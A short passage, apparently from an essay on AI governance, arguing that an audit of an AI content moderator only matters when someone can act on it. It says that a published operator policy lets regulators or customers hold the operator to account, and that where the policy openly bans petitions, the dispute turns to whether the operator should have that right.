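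An audit has no effect unless someone can act on it. If the operator has published its policy, a regulator or customer can compare the audit with the policy and hold the operator to it. If the operator openly bans petitions in that policy, the audit will only confirm that the moderator works as intended, and the dispute will be about whether the operator should have the right to make that rule.
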